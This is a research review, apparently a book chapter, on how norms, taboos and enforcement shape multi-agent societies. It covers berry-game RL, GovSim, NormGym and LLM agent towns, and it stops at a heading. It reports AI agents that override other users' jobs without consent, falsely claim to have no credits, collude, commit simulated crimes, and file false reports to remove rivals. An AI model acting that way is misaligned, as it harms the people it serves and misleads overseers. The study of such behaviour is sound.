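Köster and colleagues compared three kinds of society:

- No rule: agents have to discover the poisonous berry for themselves.
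- Useful taboo: an agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see its own mark.
- Useful and pointless taboos: eating one particular harmless berry also marks an agent.

The mark changes what punishment is worth, and it disappears once another agent has punished the offender.

| Event | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
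| Punishing a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time it took effect, they had eaten many other berries, so they could not tell which one had poisoned them. With the useful taboo, they learned to avoid it, and after the early stages the group earned more than the society without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

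Adding the pointless taboo raised the group's return further in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of taboos and divided training into ten equal periods. The society with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth (p = 0.0005), fifth (p = 0.003) and sixth (p = 0.022) periods, although the last result is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. It had no such advantage late in training, so the pointless rule sped up learning but did not raise the trained society's return.

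### Practice at punishing

The explanation is the order in which agents learn. They first stop punishing unmarked agents, a practice that is a waste for everyone. They then get better at catching marked ones. They start to avoid the berries that provoke punishment only once it has become quick and reliable.

Agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately, but punishing takes the same skill under either taboo, since an agent always has to notice a marked neighbour, approach it and aim. The pointless taboo creates more offenders, which gives agents more practice at punishing and so helps them enforce the useful taboo. Agents with two taboos at first ate more forbidden berries than agents with one, but later they ate fewer in total.

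Köster and colleagues checked this by taking agents out of their society at various points in training. They put each agent in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps, with learning turned off. Agents from societies with both taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

The link between practice and compliance also appears among populations with only the useful taboo. Those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance. One likely reason for the weaker correlation is that all of these populations punished a great deal, which left little variation to compare.

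### The price of a pointless rule

Every punishment for eating the harmless berry takes 20 points, the value of five berries, from the group and directly prevents no harm. The rule benefits the group overall only if faster learning prevents enough poisoning. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each later berry, so preventing one case of poisoning offsets one such punishment if the agent would have eaten at least seven more berries in that episode.

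An earlier version, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports a second benefit. Some populations with only the useful taboo learned to punish accurately and then relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, losing 55 points each time. No population with both taboos relapsed.

In the earlier version, Köster and colleagues also tested robustness by varying the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28 and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps. The advantage of the pointless taboo changed significantly with each of these. It tended to be larger with more players and when the poison was harder to identify, but it did not rise steadily, and among group sizes it peaked at eight players, the standard setting. They had also chosen which part of training to compare by looking at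 the standard setting, which may exaggerate the advantage there. The results are better evidence that the taboo helps under some conditions than that it helps in general.

The second rule may not need to be pointless. It helps by giving agents more practice, and a second useful taboo or a period of training with frequent offences might do the same without the waste. The experiment tests neither alternative, so it shows that a rule that looks harmful can be worth having, but not that it is the best way to get the benefit.

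Enforcement is also unusually easy to sustain here, because punishing a marked agent earns 15 points, whereas Axelrod's punishers lost points. Köster and colleagues' agents have to learn how to punish, but they have no reason to leave punishment to others.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

The first fifth of training in Köster and colleagues' experiment took 200 million steps. Agents can learn far faster if they know what form rules take and only have to work out which rules apply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave agents a list of 68 possible rules and had them judge from others' behaviour which were in force.

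The rules include prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is dirty. The learner assumes that all the other agents follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. So if an agent passes up an apple it could easily have eaten, the learner treats this as evidence of a rule.

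The learner holds a probability P(ν) for each rule ν and updates it after each action a using Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu)\propto P(a\mid\nu)\,P(\nu)$$

To find P(a | ν), it estimates the value of each action to an agent that follows the rule. Each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that value.

The learner gives each rule a starting probability of 0.05 and adopts it at 0.95, so the odds have to rise by a factor of 361. For a simplified example, suppose another agent keeps choosing between two moves that are equally good except that a possible rule forbids one of them. If there is no rule, the agent picks the permitted move half the time. If there is, a violation carries a 1-point penalty, and the agent picks the permitted move with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Each permitted move therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.46, so 16 in a row are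 enough for the learner to adopt it. Each violation multiplies the odds by 0.54.

### Fast learning, with many false rules

The game combines elements of Cleanup and Harvest with territories and social roles. In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from sanctions need millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which the newcomer gave an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the duty.

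The newcomer also adopted many rules that nobody was following. The table shows averages for societies with five active rules.

| Part of episode completed | Active rules learned | Learned rules that were active |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

These averages imply roughly four correct rules and nine incorrect ones by the end. Some of the errors are harmless, because a duty to clean when the river is 30% dirty also covers a river that is 40% dirty. Others come from treating unobserved behavior as forbidden. For example, the cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden.

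Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learn faster than trial-and-error learners, but partly because they have a head start. They begin with a reasonably accurate model of their world, a method for planning in it and a short list of possible rules that includes the right ones. Their designers also gave them a penalty for breaking any rule they believe is in force. Köster and colleagues' agents begin by moving at random and have to learn even to recognize a berry. The Bayesian method also needs much more computation per step.

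### Welfare with and without the five rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared this society with one whose experienced agents followed no rules. Collective reward kept rising in the society with rules. In the society without them, apple fields dried up rapidly, and reward did not show the same steady growth. The duty to clean contributed most. The ban on picking apples from sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because the apples left for later also went uneaten.

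This large benefit comes from following good rules, not from learning them, since three of the four agents knew the rules from the start. The baseline is also short-sighted, because agents plan 20 steps ahead and discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. An apple 20 steps away therefore counts for only 12% of its value. Selfish agents with more foresight might have cleaned the river without any rule.

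In another test, six agents aged, died and were replaced by newcomers who knew no rules. A ban on over-picking survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties disappeared even when they lived for 600. Each duty applied to only two agents, so there were few examples to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

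When three agents started without any rules, they converged on some. Each tried out possible rules, and the others took this as evidence that the rules existed. A duty for one role to clean the river emerged, but so did a ban on moving while facing east. The reported frequencies correspond to eight of the 13 runs for the cleaning duty and six for the ban.

Pointless rules are less useful here than in Köster and colleagues' berry game. These agents don't punish each other, so a ban on moving east gives them no practice at enforcement. The ban mainly restricts their movement, and their built-in penalty for violations enforces it.

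### How well language models infer a hidden norm

Language-model agents start with broad knowledge of human customs, which makes it hard to tell whether they have learned a local norm or remembered a familiar one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 50 arbitrary norms, which might forbid entering a marked area or require a zigzag queue.

A newcomer joins a simulated café, shop or similar place where the other agents follow a hidden norm, though at least one of them occasionally breaks it. A red mark appears for one step on any agent that breaks the norm, including the newcomer. After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down its final belief about the norm. Li and colleagues then test it in new episodes with that belief fixed. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without breaking the norm.

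| Agent | Joint success, familiar layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The four smaller open models scored 4% or less. Each figure for a familiar layout comes from 150 episodes, with a standard error of about 4 points, so Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat uncertain. The human figure somewhat overstates people's performance because it covers only 25 of the norms and uses the best result from about four participants for each.

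Most of the difficulty lies in working out the norm. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score by 47 points, and Opus 5 reached 96% of its goals when violations didn't count. The large models also succeeded on new layouts, which suggests that they had learned a rule rather than a route. Li and colleagues also tested the models by giving the other agents an irrelevant habit. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm, although its score fell on two of the eight norms it had previously mastered.

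The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, and dropped it only when its own move received a mark. A Bayesian learner would have lowered the rule's probability after each unpenalized violation. However, that learner has only 68 rules to consider, while a language model must come up with candidate rules itself.

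Training a small model on some of the norms raised its joint success on other norms from the same family from 0% to 13.7%, apparently seven successes in 51 episodes. The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others. The large gap between small and large models suggests that more capable systems may do better without special training. NormGym also makes learning easier than it would be outside the simulation, since its norms never change and every violation receives an immediate, public mark.

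### When penalties stop agents from learning the task

NormGym also provides the clearest case of hindered learning among these experiments. Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks from scratch for a million steps, with a separate network for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler type of network reached all its goals. With both penalties, it reached only 10.7% of them on familiar layouts.

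A plausible reason is that an untrained agent often breaks the norm while exploring, so it learns to do little, which avoids penalties, before it learns to reach its goals. The researchers removed both penalties together, so the norm's share of the loss is unknown. More training might also have closed the gap. Still, the result shows that even an immediate penalty can make a task harder to learn.

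This differs from the benefit Hughes and colleagues found. Their guilt penalty encourages agents to clean, which reduces inequality and produces apples. The norms in NormGym are arbitrary by design, so avoiding a marked area does not bring an agent closer to its goal.

The experiments also measure different kinds of learning:

| Experiment | What agents had to learn | What they had from the start |
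|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | To forage and to clean, hold back or fine | A penalty for inequality |
| Köster and colleagues | To forage, punish and avoid forbidden berries | Marks on offenders and a reward for punishing them |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Which rules applied | A model of the world and a penalty for breaking rules |
| Li and colleagues, language models | Which norm applied | General knowledge and an instruction to learn the norm |

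A faster rise in collective return can come from any of these. In Cleanup, agents may have become better at collecting apples, or more of them may have begun to clean. Testing each skill separately, as Köster and colleagues did in an empty room, can distinguish these changes.

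## Language-model agents sharing resources: moral prompts and simulated towns

Li and colleagues used arbitrary norms in NormGym because language models already know the familiar ones. That knowledge complicates every comparison between ethical and baseline societies of language-model agents, because even the baseline agents have norms before the experimenter adds any. A deep Q-network starts by moving at random, so a baseline society of such agents has only the norms it learns from rewards. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about fairness, sharing and overfishing, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful and avoid harm.

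Because a language model already has values, an experiment with a moral prompt measures only what the prompt adds to them. If the prompt makes no difference, it may be useless, or the agents may already have been behaving in the way it describes. Baselines also differ between models, so the same prompt can appear to have a large effect on one model and little or none on another.

### The GovSim fishery

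Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later experiments have adapted. In its main scenario, five fishermen share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others caught, and then discuss it in a group chat. The fish that remain double in number, up to the lake's capacity. If the month starts with h tons and the group catches H, the next month's stock h′ and the largest sustainable catch f are

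$$h'=\min\{100,\;2(h-H)\}\qquad\qquad f=\frac{h}{2}$$

The agents can sustainably catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. Over the 12 months of a run, each agent can sustainably catch 120 tons, whereas emptying the lake in the first month yields an average of 20 tons per agent.

In the baseline prompt, Piatti and colleagues explain these rules and tell each fisherman to maximize his own income over many months. They do not mention the others' welfare, and they tried to use wording that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation.

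They measure survival time in months, the share of runs that last all 12 months, the average catch per agent (called total gain) and equality, which is 1 minus the Gini index. They also report efficiency, but this is essentially the catch divided by 120. Five agents running on Llama-2-70B emptied the lake in the first month, taking 20 tons each, and so scored perfect equality.

Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in each of three scenarios: the lake, a shared pasture, and a river that factories pollute. The arithmetic is the same in all three. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full 12 months in 53% of its runs.

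How long the agents survived depended surprisingly heavily on the story. GPT-4-turbo survived all 12 months in every fishery run but only 2 months on average in the pasture. Claude 3 Opus lasted about 10 months in both and one month at the river. An agent that had worked out the sustainable amount would have done equally well in all three.

### Asking what would happen if everybody did the same

The ethical condition comes from a test associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant, which is to ask before acting what would happen if everybody did the same. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization. They apply it by adding one statement to each agent's memory, that the fish population will shrink next month if everyone catches more than F tons. The program calculates F from the current stock. They define F as the sustainable catch for the whole group, but the statement makes sense only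 if F is one person's share. Their example for the river uses 10, which fits that reading.

The table shows results for six models in the fishery, without and with the added statement.

| Model | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 0.89 → 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 20.8 → 41.9 | 0.92 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20.0 → 78.7 | 0.88 → 0.96 |
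| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20.0 → 108.9 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 108.8 → 120.0 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71.4 → 117.2 | 0.98 → 1.00 |

Across all three scenarios, the statement added an average of 4 months of survival and 29 units of catch per agent, excluding the two cases in which the baseline always survived to the end. From the published figures, the average gain in survival was about 6 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 at the river. Survival time never fell, but it stayed the same in 8 of 40 combinations of model and scenario. In all 8, the agents exhausted the resource in the first month with or without the statement. Llama-3-70B did so in the pasture, although its survival rose from 1 month to 12 with the statement in the other two scenarios.

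Piatti and colleagues do not report the catch of the worst-off agent, but the Gini index G sets a limit on how small it can be. With n agents and a mean catch of x̄,

$$\min_i x_i\;\ge\;\bar{x}\,(1-nG)$$

For Claude 3 Haiku, this gives the worst-off fisherman at least about 97 tons with the statement. The baseline average was 20 tons, so the worst-off had at most 20 there. For Llama-3-70B the lower bound is about 64 tons. The worst-off clearly gained in both cases. For GPT-3.5 the lower bound is about 11 tons, which is too low to show whether the worst-off gained. Equality fell in 16 of the 42 combinations, mostly where the resource still ran out before the end.

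### A moral principle or a catch limit?

The added statement prompts the agent to consider what happens if everyone acts alike, but it also supplies the sustainable catch limit, which the agent would otherwise have to calculate. The results for GPT-4o suggest that much of the statement's effect came from this number. Without the statement, GPT-4o agents almost never overfished and caught about 6 tons a month each, well below the sustainable limit of 10. With it, they caught nearly 10, an increase of 64%. Knowing a reliable limit could easily explain that increase, since a reminder to show restraint should not make cautious agents catch more.

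Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate tests of the skills the game requires. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch on their own at most 30% of the time, and scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This also suggests that many baseline societies may have collapsed because their agents misjudged how many fish they could sustainably catch, not because they were selfish.

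Piatti and colleagues argue that the agents fail to foresee the long-term effects of greedy choices and that universalization makes those effects easier to see. On that account, the moral question is a way of getting the agents to reason. But no condition in the experiment gives agents the number without the thought about everyone, or the thought without the number, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test a coordination method, omits the universalization statement because it would supply the reasoning that the method is meant to produce.

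*Kant-Q* (2026) puts a similar principle into the learning process instead of the prompt. It rebuilds the fishery for Q-learners that start with no knowledge of lakes or fairness and choose among eight catch sizes. The learners aim for a Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent follows the policy that would be best if everyone followed it. Ordinary Q-learners in the same fishery would be a baseline without prior norms, which no language model can provide.

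Universalization also suits the fishery because all five agents should do the same thing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a case where agents should make different choices. Nine agents choose between service A, which can complete six more jobs, and service B, which can complete two. They receive identical prompts and can't see each other's choices. In one condition, after learning that A was working again, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials, so they completed six jobs per trial and left B unused. If each agent had instead picked A with probability 0.75, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. No agent was greedy or broke a norm, so a poor group result is not in itself evidence of poor ethics.

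### Replications and newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per condition. They confirmed that large models sustain the fish stock with or without the universalization statement, while smaller models fail without it. They also placed the stronger DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same groups and found that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

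The 53% survival rate is for models from early 2024. The ordinary Qwen3-32B groups in *Social Priors* lasted all 12 months, and in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a similar resource near its capacity. Because such groups already survive, only the size of the catch and how it is shared can show whether a moral prompt helps them. The same paper also found that the resource collapsed earlier and more often when agents had unequal power. That comparison has five runs per condition, and it changes the society's rules rather than its members' morals.

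Piatti and colleagues tested a mixed population by adding a greedy newcomer to four established GPT-4o agents. The newcomer's prompt described someone who wanted money and did not care whether any fish remained. Across the three scenarios, the share of runs that lasted to the end fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

All of the lost runs were in the pasture and at the river. The fishery survived every time, with an average catch of 81 tons per agent. The appendix compares this with a baseline of 108.8, but that figure is for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's baseline was 71.4, so the average catch apparently did not fall. The established agents also received a new prompt describing them as people who cared about their village, so the newcomer's effect on an ordinary GPT-4o society is uncertain. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Talking was their only means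 of enforcement, whereas a version of the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) also lets agents report each other.

### Reasoning models in a public goods game

In a public goods game, an agent harms the group by giving too little, rather than by taking too much as a fisherman can in GovSim. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent divides 20 tokens between itself and a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally among the agents, so each token an agent contributes returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.23 to the agent itself.

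Before contributing, agents choose between two institutions, each with its own pool. In one, members can then use up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 token to the recipient's total, and each token spent on a punishment removes 3 from the target's. Agents cannot talk to each other, and the prompt gives them no goal or norm.

The experiment compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The final column below, which is not from the paper, shows what the average payoff would have been with the same contributions but no punishment.

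| Model | Type | Contribution | Payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
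| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. The ordinary models also show that a language-model baseline can be far from norm-free. Nobody told the Llama agents to cooperate, yet they contributed nearly everything, close to the 18.3 tokens that human players contributed in an earlier experiment. Purely self-interested agents with no fear of punishment would have contributed nothing. The o1-mini agents came closest to that, and some explained their choice with the same self-interested reasoning.

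Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation. Their results support this, but they don't show that reasoning causes free-riding, because the two groups of models differ in more than reasoning. In the only comparison within one model, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning caused free-riding. Most figures are averages of five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each, so the o3-mini trend is suggestive at best. The reasoning models tested were all early ones.

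Contributions are a poor guide to welfare here. Rewards move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four. If the average contribution is c and each agent hands out p punishments per round, the average payoff is

$$40+0.6\,c-4\,p$$

By this calculation, o3-mini at high effort lost about 10.6 tokens per agent per round to punishment. It contributed the most of any reasoning model but still ended below the 40 tokens that a group of complete free-riders would have kept. GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer than Llama but earned more because it hardly punished. Fines were similarly wasteful in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest game.

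### One agent for each user

People are starting to give agents tasks that compete for the same calendar, budget or computer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) asked whether a group of users does better with one agent each or with a single coordinator for everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a token budget for overnight jobs, programmers queuing to merge code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a joint meal or trip.

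The table shows results for two of the five models. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the maximum possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. Agents in the teams could message each other.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
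|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user makes a request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Without messages, teams reached only 7% of the best possible value in this setting and 2% in the setting with the token budget.

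Both sides of this comparison use the same models and neither has an added norm, so neither is an ethical society. But the comparison shows how far a group's results can fall while its members' values stay the same. Many of the causes were practical. With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything dropped from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the fourth setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it had the request in view only 47–67% of the time when it ordered. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% for just rerunning them.

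Under the token budget, good conduct also conflicted with the group's total. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a norm against interfering might lower the total in this setting, even if most users would want that norm. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

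The clinic experiment comes closest to testing an added norm. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the team not to offer urgent patients alternatives in place of a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to complete the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than their coordinators, but the coordinators had not received the new instructions, so this does not show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. The comparison of each team before and after the new instructions is sound because the model stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

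### Five towns with five sets of minds

The company Emergence AI instead kept the instructions the same and changed the model. Its simulated town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents vote on laws. Ten agents live there for 15 days. Each has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and a store of energy that runs down constantly. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote. The company ran one town on each of four models and a fifth on a mixture of all four.

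The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's web account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The Gini index of credits comes from the company's longer paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), and covers only agents still alive at the end.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 0.51 |
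| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | – |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 0.59 |

Crime and survival are barely related in these results, which complicates the Claude town's apparent success as an ethical society. The Grok town had roughly 46 crimes a day over the about four days it lasted. The Gemini town had the same daily rate for 15 days, and nobody there died. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all ten agents died within a week because they failed to do what was needed to stay alive. Survival seems to have depended at least as much on managing energy as on preventing crime.

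Leaving out the dead also makes the mixed town look more equal than it was. If its seven dead agents count as having no credits, its Gini index rises from 0.59 to about 0.88. The figures for the Claude and Gemini towns stay the same because nobody died there.

The Claude agents did not do best on every ethical measure either. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of credits and looked at cases where an agent pleaded that it had nothing left when it still had credits. They confirmed 18 in the Claude town, the most of any town. The Grok town had only 4, but over a much shorter time, so its rate per agent per day was about the same.

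### Why a change of model is not a test of ethics

All five towns had the same laws against violence, theft and arson, so none of them was a baseline without norms. The towns differed in which models ran the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini differ in their moral training, but also in size, planning ability, skill with the town's roughly 120 tools, and how literally they follow a prompt. Any of these differences could help an agent survive or stay within the law.

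The last difference was important because the prompts gave conflicting instructions about violence. They described it as criminal, but they also listed punching and intimidation among the ways for an agent to restore its "influence", one of its basic needs. The conflict mediator's role description recommended physical confrontations. An agent that punched a neighbour may have had weak values, or it may have followed the instructions that encouraged violence.

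Researchers can attribute a result to ethics only if they keep the same model and change nothing but its moral instructions or moral training. GovSim changes the instructions, though the statement it adds also contains a number. Tennant and colleagues changed the training by fine-tuning copies of one small model with different moral rewards. Emergence AI says its findings are not meant as causal claims about the models.

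The company ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and reports figures from one representative run of each. It says the overall character of each town was the same in every run, but the numbers varied. This consistency makes it less likely that the broad contrasts, such as the peaceful Claude town and the violent Gemini one, are due to chance, but it doesn't support small differences such as a Gini index of 0.48 against 0.51.

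Even the crime count for a single run is uncertain. The web account reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237. The paper also gives two arson counts for one agent, Flora, with 28 in one passage and 56 in another.

Akkil and colleagues' boldest conclusion, drawn from the mixed town, is that agents adopt the norms of those around them. They cite the fact that Claude agents broke the law there and Grok agents broke it far less than in their own town. The Claude evidence is three illegal acts in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had twice burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade then threatened Flora once and robbed it twice. Akkil and colleagues report no comparable provocation in the Claude town, so Kade may have had the same values in both places.

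The Grok figures look stronger, with violations falling from 4.6% of actions in the Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town, but the two figures cover different roles. The Grok town's average includes all ten roles, among them the conflict mediator, who was in the first fight. In the mixed town, Grok agents filled only three roles, and the mediator ran on Gemini. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would show how much of the drop remains.

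## Enforcing norms among compliant and non-compliant language-model agents

In Emergence AI's simulated towns, laws alone did not prevent crime. Several experiments from 2026 tested the effects of enforcing a norm, and in each, the norm's benefit depended on who enforced it and how.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, ran the same simulated market under three conditions. Two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of two products to make, and they can collude by each taking over one product. The firms face no rule in the first condition, and their prompts forbid collusion in the second. In the third, a program monitors their output and imposes warnings, rising fines and temporary suspensions. Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule and 5.6% with enforcement, while the written rule alone brought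 no reliable improvement. The program penalizes the same market concentration and specialization that define the collusion score, so the result mainly shows that the firms respond to penalties.

That enforcer sees every firm's output and has no stake in the market. On a large platform, checking everything may be too expensive. Enforcement may then have to rely on agents reporting each other, and some of those agents will break the norms themselves.

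### Three worlds with peer reporting

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied populations split evenly between compliant and non-compliant agents. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the main experiments used eight random seeds.

| World | Agents | Action each round | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Post an advertisement | Votes from 64 simulated users |
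| Competing chatbots | 16, 32 or 64 | Answer the same request as one opponent | 1 for winning a vote of five simulated users |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Catch up to 100 fish from a shared lake | Fish caught |

The norms come from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries, and every agent's prompt includes them. The fishery is adapted from GovSim, with fish that recover more slowly. A full lake holds 3,000 fish, and the stock can grow by at most 225 per round. If every agent took the maximum, 20 agents would destroy the fishery in the second round of fishing, and four agents would destroy it in the thirteenth.

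Any agent can report any other. Under the simplest rule, a single report removes its target, which earns nothing from then on.

### A matched control for fine-tuning

To produce non-compliant agents, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. They gave the compliant agents the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

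Both kinds of agent share a base model and a training procedure, which makes the comparison much cleaner than one between Claude and Gemini towns. If the compliant agents had run on the original model, any difference might have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the content of the training. However, training on bad advice and faulty code may make a model more careless as well as less ethical, so some false reports could be honest mistakes.

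The agents trained on bad data broke norms considerably more often in all three worlds, as judged by a language model, even though neither set of training examples involved those worlds or reporting. A more expensive judge model gave the same verdict on 81–89% of agents. The cheaper judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the more expensive one found, so the reported violation rates are probably too low.

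### Who gains from a false report

The simple rule removed innocent compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant violators in the marketing and chatbot worlds. Agents trained on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports in those worlds than in the fishery. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, and the rule removed violators faster than innocent agents.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what agents stand to gain. In marketing, removing a competitor frees up votes, whether or not that competitor was honest. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a non-compliant agent benefits from reporting it accurately.

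The share of violators in each world supports this explanation. Among the agents that both judges checked, the cheaper judge flagged 31% in marketing, 56% in the chatbot world and 55% in the fishery. An agent that picked its targets at random would have been right about equally often in the chatbot world and the fishery. But agents in the fishery see everyone's catch, while chatbot agents see only their last opponent's answer and a leaderboard. Accurate reports may have been easier to make in the fishery for that reason. Hiding the catches would test this.

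The fishery was vulnerable to some kinds of non-compliant agents. When the researchers prompted agents to compete ruthlessly, those agents filed so many false reports that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

The main pattern is otherwise fairly robust. It also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the number of agents did not clearly affect the rate of false reports. In the marketing world, increasing the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports from agents trained on bad data and more accurate ones from agents trained on good data.

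### Keeping score of the reporters

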